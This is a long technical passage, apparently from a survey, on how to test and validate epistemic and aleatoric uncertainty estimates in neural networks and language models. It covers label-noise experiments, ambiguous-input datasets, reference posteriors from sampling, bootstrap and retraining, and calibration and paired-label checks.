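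De Jong and colleagues also found that pretraining changes the result. An ensemble of three networks, all started from the same ImageNet weights, had an error of 0.545 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch, and its epistemic uncertainty estimates were very low. The comparison also changed the architecture and the number of networks, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. The finding matters for the 2024 benchmark because it used pretrained networks on ImageNet.

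When they trained three networks from scratch on ImageNet, the mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with accuracy lost to label noise, while the aleatoric score still had a correlation of 0.947 with accuracy lost to missing data. They conclude that the epistemic half of the problem is solved in this setting. The evidence for that is thin because the experiment used one run at four noise levels, and with four points a 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends from about −0.96 to 0.96. A score that rises and then falls as label noise increases can also have a correlation of zero.

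### Fixed label counts in published experiments

De Jong and colleagues kept the number of labels constant while adding noise, so their test does not hold the amount of information in the data constant. The test also conflicts with their definition of epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the learned function and the true one, because noisier labels increase that distance on average.

Using a correlation makes the problem worse because a correlation does not depend on the size of a change. In the reference model with nine labels and noise variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the exact epistemic variance has a correlation of 0.997 with the noise variance. An exact estimator would therefore have an Uncertainty Disentanglement Error of about 0.25 from this condition alone. With 900 labels, the same change in noise would raise the epistemic variance only from 0.001 to about 0.004, but the correlation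 would be just as high. By contrast, the useless score 1/(1 + n) satisfies both epistemic conditions, because it falls as data are added and does not depend on label noise.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* replaces between 10% and 50% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and divides the percentage rise in the epistemic score by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score. This ratio reflects the size of the change, but its correct value can be above zero. When the noise variance in the reference model rises by 300%, from 1 to 4, with nine labels, the epistemic variance rises by 208%, so the ratio is 0.69. For the mutual information in the example with 98 labels, the ratio is 0.014. A low ratio is therefore a reasonable target for the mutual information scores in the paper, but a variance score should have a higher one.

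Other experiments swap labels only between certain classes. *Position* (2026) swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10. The aleatoric score rose and accuracy fell, but the relationship between the aleatoric and epistemic scores hardly changed. Images with more aleatoric uncertainty still had more epistemic uncertainty. The paper concludes that the link comes from the model and not from noisy labels. However, label swaps cannot rule out that the scores are linked because images that are hard to label are also unusual.

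Swapping labels in only a few classes also makes it possible to test whether uncertainty stays the same in the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) swapped labels between two classes of simulated DNA sequences. With 15% of the labels swapped, uncertainty in those two classes rose between 16-fold and 64-fold. It also rose in the untouched classes, about fourfold with Monte Carlo dropout and between fivefold and twelvefold with an ensemble, depending on how many labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that a Bayesian network's extra uncertainty spreads through filters that all classes share, but they could not confirm this. Some of the spread may be correct if the classes depend on the same features.

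The expected result can even be reversed. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) corrupted the answers in worked examples in a transformer's context but left the query clean. Both scores rose, and the epistemic score rose more with a Laplace approximation than with IVON. The researchers had thought corrupted examples might mainly raise epistemic uncertainty because they make the task harder to infer. That reasoning matches the exact calculation in the reference model, where noisier evidence also leaves more to learn.

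None of these experiments added labels to make up for the noise. To do so, a tester can start with a small part of a large dataset, so that enough examples remain to restore the lost information. This is easier on synthetic data, because the tester can draw several noisy labels for each input.

### Ambiguous digits

A tester can also use inherently ambiguous inputs instead of corrupting labels. An ordinary digit classifier gives an uncertain prediction for both a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 and a photograph of a shoe, but only the shoe should have a high epistemic score. MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains few ambiguous examples, so a score that doesn't distinguish the two cases can still do well on it. Dirty-MNIST adds artificial ambiguous digits to MNIST. A network trained on the combined dataset can learn that these digits are ambiguous, so its epistemic score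 for them should be low.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing an ambiguous version of MNIST step-by-step*, describe how they made the ambiguous digits. They wanted images that a person would recognise as digits without being able to say which ones. They trained a generative network on MNIST, then produced new images by sampling at random and by blending the network's internal codes for real digits. They screened the results with a separate ensemble of five classifiers, rejecting images with high mutual information and choosing the rest to cover a wide range of predictive entropies.

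This selection makes the test partly circular. Every image in the set had low mutual information under one ensemble, so a similar ensemble is likely to pass whether or not its score is correct. The screening would also miss a strange image if all five classifiers agreed on it. The dataset is a fairer test of methods that work differently, such as feature density. Anyone testing an ensemble should have people check the images instead.

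### Questions with several right answers

Retraining a language model on noisier text is too expensive for most testers, so they compare questions that have one right answer with questions that have several. "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three right answers, so a model that spreads its answers over heat, fuel and oxygen may know the subject perfectly.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why many scores work only when there is one right answer. They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p* ln(p*/p), where p* holds the true answer probabilities and p holds the model's. Suppose only the first of two answers is right. A model that predicts (0.5, 0.5) then has an error of 0.693 nats and one that predicts (0.9, 0.1) has an error of 0.105 nats, so the prediction with higher entropy has the larger error. If both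 answers are equally right, the errors are 0 and 0.511 nats, and the order reverses. A score computed from p alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the same p can be exactly right in one and badly wrong in the other.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They added these estimates to 468 questions with several answers from *MAQA* (2024) and 2,553 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The table shows the probability that a score ranks two questions in the same order as their errors, given as a range over six models. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, and the linear probe predicts the error from the model's internal state.

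| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Repeating a candidate answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The scores lost most of their usefulness on questions with several answers, even the score based on repeating a candidate answer, which was designed for such questions. *MAQA* had also found a larger drop on its own questions than on AmbigQA. It explains that most AmbigQA questions still ask for a single answer, so models respond to them much as they do to ordinary questions.

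The theoretical argument against mutual information is weaker than the experimental one. Tomov and colleagues point out that members of an ensemble can disagree completely while their average equals p*, so mutual information can be high when the error is zero. But an expected error can be correct even if the actual error happens to be zero in one case, as in the first section's example of errors that cancel. The experiment's chance-level results over hundreds of questions are harder to dismiss, though an ensemble of three different language models is only a rough substitute for draws from a posterior.

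The error measure can also be high when a model isn't missing any knowledge. Suppose a model answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and "heat" and "fuel" 1% of the time each. All its answers are right, but with the Wikipedia estimates of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, its error is 2.18 nats. The model may have learned all three answers and just give one of them far more often.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, controlled for topic by writing 539 sets of three related questions. One version has a single answer, another accepts any of several, and a third leaves out information needed to answer it. On three language models, uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best in the single-answer version. No method was best on all three versions. Scores that combine probabilities with agreement between samples did best on single-answer questions, but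 probability-based scores could do better when several answers were right, and asking the model to state its confidence worked well on the incomplete questions. However, the three versions do not hold the model's knowledge fixed. Naming any valid answer is easier than naming a particular one, and accuracy was 70.5% to 76.6% in the version with several answers, against 64.7% to 69.0% with one.

### What can be separated in a language model

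Since the answer probabilities are not enough, a method needs another source of information, such as a prediction of whether the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a classifier to make this prediction and used its output to adjust six uncertainty scores. With Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA. For all six scores together, the ratio rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

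Knowledge of the ambiguity cannot explain all of the improvement. On TriviaQA, the ratio for the method that repeats a candidate answer rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the predicted ambiguity, but was 0.196 with the actual ambiguity labels. The classifier takes uncertainty scores as input, so its predictions may also contain other information about likely errors. The low starting value is also surprising, because Tomov and colleagues found that the same method worked well on TriviaQA. Differences in implementation may therefore matter as much as the method's design.

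Ambiguity and missing knowledge seem to affect a model's internal state differently. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model was unsure of an answer. Creating training examples by artificially removing knowledge improved the probes in 11 of 12 settings, while training on ambiguous questions improved them in only 8 and often made them much worse.

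A larger model can provide the missing information for next-word predictions. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treated a small model's uncertainty as epistemic wherever a much larger model was confident. Linear probes on the small model's internal state predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9, and above 0.8 on unfamiliar kinds of text such as computer code. Where both models were uncertain, the label "aleatoric" covers both true ambiguity and facts neither model had learned.

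Ahdritz and colleagues describe a more direct method, by Johnson and colleagues, that trains a model to predict two answers to the same question. If the model has learned that two answers are equally likely, it should predict that two independent answers will match half the time. If it has learned that one answer has a probability of 0.9 but not which one, it should predict that they will match 82% of the time. The single-answer prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so only the prediction for the pair differs. The method needs training questions with more than one independent answer.

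A tester who can fine-tune a language model can also run a controlled version of the label-noise test with invented facts. In the training text, one question always appears with the same answer, a second appears with two answers equally often, and a third does not appear. The epistemic score should be high only for the third question. If the score is a variance, the second question needs many more examples than the first for the comparison to be fair.

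## Checking the score against a reference answer

Most of the tests so far check whether a score rises, falls or stays the same, so a score can pass them and still be far too small. For example, the linear ensemble with small starting weights passed the doubling test with a hundredth of the exact variance. To check the size of a score, the tester needs a reference answer from a slower method. The usual choices, ordered roughly from least to most computation, are an exact posterior, long Monte Carlo sampling, refitting on bootstrap samples and retraining on new datasets from a simulator. These methods define epistemic uncertainty differently, so they can give different numbers for the same input.

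### Exact posteriors

The posterior has a formula for the reference model, for Gaussian process regression, and for a coin whose unknown probability of heads has a Beta prior. The tester gives the estimator the same data, prior and noise variance as the formula, then divides each score by the exact value. A ratio of 0.01 at every query suggests a wrong scale, but if the ratio varies between queries, the scores don't correctly reflect what the data constrain.

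An exact posterior covers uncertainty about the parameters, given the prior and the form of the model, but not the possibility that the form is wrong. Suppose the true function is w₁a² instead of the reference model's w₁a, with w₁ = 1. The two functions agree at (1, 0), so 99 labels there can't expose the error. At (2, 0) the model predicts about 2 and the true mean is 4, so the squared error is about 4, while the exact posterior variance is only 0.04. An estimator that returns 0.04 still passes, because the test only compares its score with the variance computed under the model's assumptions.

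### Long Monte Carlo sampling

Neural networks have no such formula, but a tester can draw weights from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The simplest sampler starts from some weights and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior density rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one. Over a long run, the share of time the sampler spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to make longer moves. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls it the gold standard for network posteriors, but highly impractical because of the computation it requires.

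For small networks, sampling the posterior can provide a reference answer. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) drew 1,000 samples per chain for networks with about 700 weights. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) used sampling to check transformers of the same family as TabPFN. They generated tables whose labels came from a random network with two hidden layers of 16 units, and ran 24 chains per table. The transformer's loss was close to that of the sampled posterior, but slightly higher.

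A tester can also use logarithmic loss to check the reference itself. When the data come from the prior, no predictor can have a lower expected logarithmic loss than the exact posterior's average prediction. Hülskamp and colleagues note that in earlier work the sampler did worse than the transformer it was used to evaluate, so the sampler cannot have been accurate enough. A tester should also start several chains from different weights and confirm that they give the same score. Even then, a variance score needs about 800 independent draws for a relative standard error of 5%, and successive draws from a chain are not independent.

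The comparison has to include the epistemic score, not only the predictions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and used the result as a reference for methods that need less computation. One measure was total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. By this measure, ensembles were closer to the reference than two stochastic-gradient samplers were, although the ensembles' predictions were more confident than the reference. But total variation compares average predictions, so it cannot detect a wrong epistemic score when the averages agree.

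A sampled posterior accounts for the same sources of uncertainty as an exact one. Neither includes the randomness of ordinary training, which chooses a few sets of weights instead of sampling them in proportion to their posterior probability.

### Refitting on bootstrap samples

The bootstrap uses only the data at hand to estimate how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on a different sample. In the classic version, the tester draws n examples from the training set with replacement, retrains the model and repeats. Each sample misses about 37% of the original examples. In *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, Jain and Bates (2025) instead give every example a random weight from a Dirichlet distribution, so all of them still contribute to training. They then treat the refitted models as draws from a posterior and compute the mutual information.

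They prove that the result approaches the Bayesian mutual information as n grows. Both quantities approach

(1/2n) Σₖ σₖ²/pₖ,

where pₖ is the true probability of class k and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of it across repeated datasets. The proof expands the entropy to second order, which gives the familiar approximation of variance divided by twice the mean. It then uses the fact that the posterior and the bootstrap distribution approach normal distributions with the same variance. For a coin, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both sides, so the sum equals 1, which gives the earlier approximation of 1/(2n).

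With little data, the bootstrap and Bayesian scores can differ greatly. After a single coin flip that lands heads, every reweighted dataset contains only heads, so the bootstrap score is 0. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior has a score of 0.137 nats after the same flip. The bootstrap can't represent outcomes that are missing from the sample, which makes it a poor reference for inputs far from the data.

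The theorem also assumes that some parameter setting gives the true probabilities, which rules out bias, and that the data identify this setting. Jain and Bates say that neural networks would never be expected to meet these conditions. They concede that a guarantee for large datasets can seem meaningless for uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

### Resampling and random seeds

Retraining a network also changes its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates use the chain rule to separate the effect of the seed from the effect of resampling the data. They train several networks on each bootstrap dataset and average the predictions within each dataset. The mutual information between these averages measures the effect of resampling. The average mutual information among networks trained on the same dataset measures the effect of the seed. An ordinary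 ensemble trains every network on the full dataset, so it measures only the effect of the seed.

On CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten bootstrap datasets. In a linear fit, the seed part was five times the resampling part. Across test images, the seed part correlated at 0.87 with the score of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. They conclude that ensembles work well because ensembles capture the larger part. A 2026 version of the paper, retitled *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, adds ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions and news articles. Its fitted slopes of the resampling part against the seed part range from 0.21 to 0.55, so the resampling part, which ordinary ensembles omit, isn't always small.

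Some of the resampling part may be seed noise. An average over ten seeds still varies with the choice of seeds, with a tenth of the variance of a single network. The calculated resampling part would therefore be about 10% of the seed part even if resampling had no effect. The 11% mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10 is barely higher. For a variance score, the tester can correct for this seed noise by dividing the variance within datasets by the number of seeds and subtracting the result from the variance between datasets.

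Jain and Bates also compared the bootstrap with real new data. From a large collection of house-number photographs, they took eleven separate training sets of 50,000 images. They trained a ten-network ensemble on each of ten sets and on each of ten bootstrap versions of the eleventh. For every test image, they measured how much the ensemble's average probability for the correct class varied across the ten new datasets and across the ten bootstrap versions. The two spreads had a correlation of 0.84, and the spread across new datasets was slightly larger.

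The disagreement within one ensemble tracked the spread across new datasets less closely and was often much larger. Averaging ten networks removes most of the seed randomness, so the members differ more from one another than their average would change after retraining. The tester therefore has to decide whether the score should describe a single network or the averaged prediction.

### Retraining on fresh datasets

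With a simulator, the tester can generate as many new training sets as needed. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) define a reference distribution as the spread of a model's predictions at an input when the model is trained on independent datasets of the same size. They stress that this distribution depends on the choice of model, loss and optimiser, and is not necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty.

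They used it to check evidential networks on a two-class problem with one input, training ordinary networks on 100 simulated datasets to obtain the reference. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from it at sample sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000. The training losses explain why:

- One loss averages the error over the second-order distribution. By Jensen's inequality, a single point at the mean never has a higher loss, so training pushes the score towards zero however few examples there are.
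- Another loss uses only the average prediction. A Beta(1, 1) and a Beta(50, 50) distribution both predict 0.5 and have the same loss, but their variances are 0.083 and 0.0025, so the data cannot determine the score.
- A penalty that favours wide distributions prevents both problems, but its strength then sets the overall level of the score.

### Bias, data and training randomness

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, extend this reference by also changing the random seed. They distinguish four sources of epistemic uncertainty:

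- Bias: the average trained model differs from the true function, because the model is too restricted or the data are too few.
- Data variance: another dataset of the same size would give a different model.
- Training-procedure variance: another random seed would give a different model from the same data.
- Distribution shift: the relation between inputs and labels differs between training and use.

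If f is the true function, σ² the noise variance, D the dataset and γ the random seed, the expected squared error of a prediction ŷ is

σ² + E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ]) + (E[ŷ] − f)².

Besides noise, the formula has terms for training-procedure variance, data variance and squared bias. It has no term for distribution shift because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The simulation makes the same assumption, so it measures only the other three sources of uncertainty.

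The simulated function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), with inputs from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution and noise that grows with x. The function completes nearly eight cycles between 0 and 1, about six of them below x = 0.1, where only 3% of the inputs fall. For training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. They then ran eight uncertainty methods on the same problem. The table gives averages over the test inputs. Variational inference fits a simple distribution over the weights to the posterior.

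| Method | Variance score, 100 examples | Variance score, 500 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble on bootstrap samples | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
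| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bias is often larger than the score. The bias is a distance and the score is a squared distance, but the conclusion still holds for the ensemble when the bias is squared. With 100 examples, the ensemble's squared bias averages at least 0.147², or 0.022, which is three times its score.

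The networks report this bias as noise. A network that predicts a mean f̂ and a noise variance s usually minimises the average of (y − f̂)²/(2s) + ½ ln s. For a fixed f̂, the best s is

σ² + (f − f̂)².

A low epistemic score doesn't guarantee that the noise estimate is right. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a noise variance of 0.26. If every member of an ensemble makes this same error, the epistemic score is 0 and the aleatoric estimate is 0.26. In the simulation, the ensemble still overestimated the noise in the rapidly oscillating region with 500 examples, even though its epistemic score had fallen.

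Jiménez and colleagues also conclude that each method captures only part of the variance. An ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so its score can reflect only the variance from the training procedure. With 100 examples, however, three methods gave more variance than the reference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimates of the noise standard deviation were also off by 7.87 on average, compared with 0.25 for the retrained networks. With at most 1,000 draws for a network of about 30,000 weights, the chains had probably not converged, so these results are weak evidence about the true posterior. The evidential network's average score with 500 examples equals the reference value, but its noise estimates were the second worst. A tester should compare scores input by input, since errors at different inputs can cancel in an average.

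Differences in training may also have affected the comparison. The reference networks were trained for 500 epochs, but the listed settings for the ensemble are 50, 250 and 500 epochs. Comparing an estimator with a reference can isolate the estimator's errors only if both were trained the same way.

### A reference from real data

A very large dataset can replace the simulator. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the training procedure and 0.0033 from the data. An ensemble trained on 1% of the records had an average score of 0.0083, much closer to the training-procedure part than to the full reference variance. Its score was below the reference for about 80% of the test trips according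 to the paper's text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

The data part, 0.0033, may again include seed noise. With five networks per subset, about a fifth of the training-procedure variance, or 0.0019, remains in the averages. Unless the researchers subtracted it, this noise would account for more than half of the data part.

Real data also make bias harder to measure, because nobody knows the true function. To estimate the noise, Jiménez and colleagues trained five networks on all 1.2 million records and averaged their predicted noise variances. Any error those networks share would count as noise in this reference estimate too.

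### Why the references disagree

The table shows the references applied to the reference model with nine labels at (1, 0). The last three rows use gradient descent without a penalty, from random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bootstrap value is an average over possible datasets.

| Method | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, prior variance 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
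| Exact posterior, prior variance 4 | 0.108 | 4 |
| Bootstrap refits | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| Retraining on fresh datasets | 0.111 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0 | 0.01 |

At (0, 1), the ordinary ensemble's score equals the retraining answer but is a hundred times smaller than the exact posterior answer with a prior variance of 1. The ensemble with noisy labels and random priors proposed by Osband and colleagues matches that posterior at both inputs, but its score at (0, 1) is a hundred times larger than the retraining answer. Neither method has a bug. The prior affects only the Bayesian answer. Raising the standard deviation of the starting weights to 1 raises the retraining answer from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the Bayesian answer unchanged. The retraining answer also depends on the data source. If the simulator's noise variance were 4, the retraining answer at (1, 0) would be 0.444. A test result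 should therefore include which reference was used, along with its prior or its data source and training procedure.

The Bayesian and retraining answers differ because of bias. Suppose the model predicts with the posterior mean. At (1, 0), retraining gives a variance of 0.09, and the squared bias is w₁²/100, which averages 0.01 over the prior. These add up to the exact posterior variance, 0.1. At (0, 1), the prediction is always 0, so the variance is 0 and the squared bias averages 1. The posterior variance therefore includes bias on average, provided the true function is a typical draw from the prior. The criticism by Jiménez and colleagues applies to a Bayesian score when the prior or the model is wrong, for example when a model built for smooth functions is used on one that oscillates rapidly.

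### From small problems to large networks

Agreement with the reference on a toy problem may not carry over to a large network. Hülskamp and colleagues could compute a reference only because they replaced the usual labelling mechanism with a small network. They say no reference can be computed for the priors behind production models or for real data.

The published numbers support the objection. The ensemble's average score was 17% of the retraining reference in the simulation with 100 examples, 31% with 500, and 64% on the taxi data. A correction factor calculated on one of these problems would therefore be wrong for the others.

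A failure on a small problem is more informative than a pass. If an estimator gives the wrong variance for two weights, even with the right prior and enough draws, the error is in the formula or the code and will remain on a larger network. A pass shows that the calculation can work, but the estimator may still fail on a large network because of approximations that the small problem lacks.

Experiments like those on taxi trips and house numbers fall between the two, since they use real data but train on only part of it. The tester can repeat them with larger subsets and check whether the ratio of score to reference stabilizes. Training on the full dataset leaves no fresh data for retraining.

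Pretrained models add another gap. In Jain and Bates's experiment on news articles, every network started from the same pretrained language model, so the seed part covered only the randomness of fine-tuning. Hülskamp and colleagues pretrained several models independently and found that the models still disagreed as model size and pretraining data grew. They split the models' average error into the error of the combined prediction and the improvement from combining the models. The improvement can be estimated from simulated data, even for large models. Measuring the combined prediction's error relative to the exact posterior requires a reference, and disagreement between the models does not reveal that error.

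## How the tests relate to calibration and task benchmarks

Most papers evaluate uncertainty by measuring calibration or by checking how well a score works in a practical task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, rather than with unit tests. These evaluations use real data and need no reference posterior, but an estimator can do well on them even if its epistemic score is wrong.

### Calibration error and interval coverage

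To measure calibration error, a tester sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive labels. If a bin has an average prediction of 0.8 and 70% of its labels are positive, the difference is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the test set is finite. If a bin contains 100 predictions of 0.5, chance alone produces an average difference of 0.04.

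For regression, the usual measure is interval coverage, the share of test labels that fall inside the predicted intervals. A 95% interval should contain 95% of them.

Neither calibration nor log loss isolates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair and that another always lands the same way, but does not know which way. The forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Both forecasts are calibrated, because half of all one-way coins land heads, and both have an expected log loss of ln 2. But the epistemic score should be 0 for the fair coin and ln 2 for the one-way coin. Similarly, the collapsed ensemble in Young's experiment could be calibrated while failing to report the correct epistemic score of 0.368.

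*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a stricter condition called epistemic calibration. Among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the share of positive labels should equal the mean of that distribution. Suppose a model gives some inputs a narrow distribution around 0.5 and others a wide one around 0.5, but 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have positive labels. The two errors cancel in an ordinary calibration check, but epistemic calibration catches them. It only checks means, though, so a model would still pass if it assigned the wide distribution to the fair coin and the narrow one to the one-way coin.

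### Four problems with a single test set

In regression, testers often judge an estimator by its coverage or log loss on one test set. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes criticised this practice in a 2021 paper and recommended repeated simulations instead. The reference model with nine labels at (1, 0) illustrates four problems:

- Both measures depend only on total uncertainty. At (1, 0), an estimator that reports an epistemic variance of 0 and a noise variance of 1.1 gives the same intervals as a correct one that reports 0.1 and 1.
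- Coverage averages over inputs. If half the test inputs are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), intervals of ±2.47 around the mean prediction contain about 95% of labels on average over the prior. They contain 98% at (1, 0) and 92% at (0, 1).
- A trained model makes one particular error at each input. The correct 95% interval at (0, 1) is ±2.77 around 0. It contains 99.4% of the labels there if w₂ is 0, but only 78% if w₂ is 2. Collecting more test labels does not help, because they all share the same w₂.
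- A better log loss does not guarantee better intervals. Suppose an estimator knows w₂ exactly but reports a noise variance of 2. Its average log loss at (0, 1) is 0.25 nats lower than that of the exact posterior, yet its 95% intervals contain 99.4% of the labels.

A simulation avoids the middle two problems if the tester draws new weights and new training data for each repetition and records coverage separately at each input. The tester also knows the true function, so the epistemic part can have its own intervals.

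### Scoring pairs of labels

Flipping each coin twice distinguishes the fair coin from the one-way coin. The fair coin has four equally likely outcomes, so the best forecast of a pair has an expected log loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.386 nats. The one-way coin can only give two heads or two tails, so the best forecast has an expected log loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

For two flips of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the correct forecast assigns 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed outcome. Its expected loss is 1.165 nats, compared with 1.386 for a forecast that treats the flips as independent. The difference of 0.222 equals the fall in the mutual information score after one flip, from 0.368 to 0.146. Exaggerating epistemic uncertainty also increases the loss. If the coin is fair, the first forecast has an expected loss of 1.650, while the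 independent forecast still has 1.386.

In 2021, Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed, a set of benchmark problems that scores joint predictions for many inputs at once as well as predictions for single inputs. Some popular Bayesian deep-learning methods did badly on the joint predictions even where their single-input predictions were accurate.

Joint scoring can use one label per input, because labels at different inputs can depend on the same unknown. In the reference model, labels at (0, 1) and (0, 2) both depend on w₂. A correct joint forecast has an expected loss 0.255 nats lower than a forecast that treats them as independent. For two labels at (1, 0), where the model has learned w₁ fairly well, the difference is only 0.004 nats. Scores at randomly chosen inputs may therefore barely distinguish the two forecasts, especially in high dimensions, where few pairs of inputs are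 closely related. In later work, Osband and colleagues addressed this problem by drawing many labels at two randomly chosen inputs.

### Second-order calibration

With repeated labels for the same input, a tester can check the size of a variance score directly. If θ is the true probability of a positive label, p is the prediction, and y₁ and y₂ are independent labels coded as 0 or 1, then

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (θ − p)².

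The noise cancels because the two labels are independent. For a prediction of 0.5, the product averages 0 for the fair coin and is always 0.25 for the one-way coin. The tester groups inputs with similar variance scores, averages the product in each group and compares that average with the scores. At p = 0.5, a thousand pairs give a standard error of about 0.008, which is enough to check a score of 0.16. Checking a score of 0.01 with a standard error of 10% of the score would take about 62,500 pairs.

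In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) call a model second-order calibrated if, within every group of inputs it treats alike, its prediction equals the average true probability and its reported variance equals the variance of the true probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of independent labels for the same input. A model trained to predict such pairs therefore provides a variance score, p(q − p), where p is the probability it initially gives an answer and q is the probability it gives that answer after being shown it once, as in the earlier method of repeating a candidate answer.

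They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each class. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the pixels in the centre of each image. The table compares the average variance score with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

| Method | Score, standard task | Squared error, standard task | Score, harder task | Squared error, harder task |
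|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its variance score stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03. The comparison somewhat favours the pair method because its training objective matches the test. The other methods received the same labels, but as separate examples.

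A score that is the same for every input can pass a check of second-order calibration. Suppose half the inputs have a true probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.9. A model that ignores the input and always reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 is second-order calibrated. The tester should therefore also check that the score varies between inputs. Second-order calibration is also guaranteed only on average over inputs like those in the test set, so the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

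The two labels must be independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to regression, proves that a model trained on pairs containing the same label twice can estimate only the total uncertainty. If a data-loading bug duplicated labels, the model would learn that the second label always matches the first, so q would be 1 and the variance score for a fair coin would be 0.25 instead of 0.

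### Higher-order calibration

With two labels per input, a tester can estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the whole second-order distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to k labels per input. Its example is a model that gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of needing a cast. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half of them clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. One label per scan gives an even split in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

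A model is higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches the actual distribution of true probabilities among the inputs assigned that distribution. Within that group, its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise, and its mutual information score equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. This guarantee holds without the assumptions about how the data arose that an exact posterior requires.

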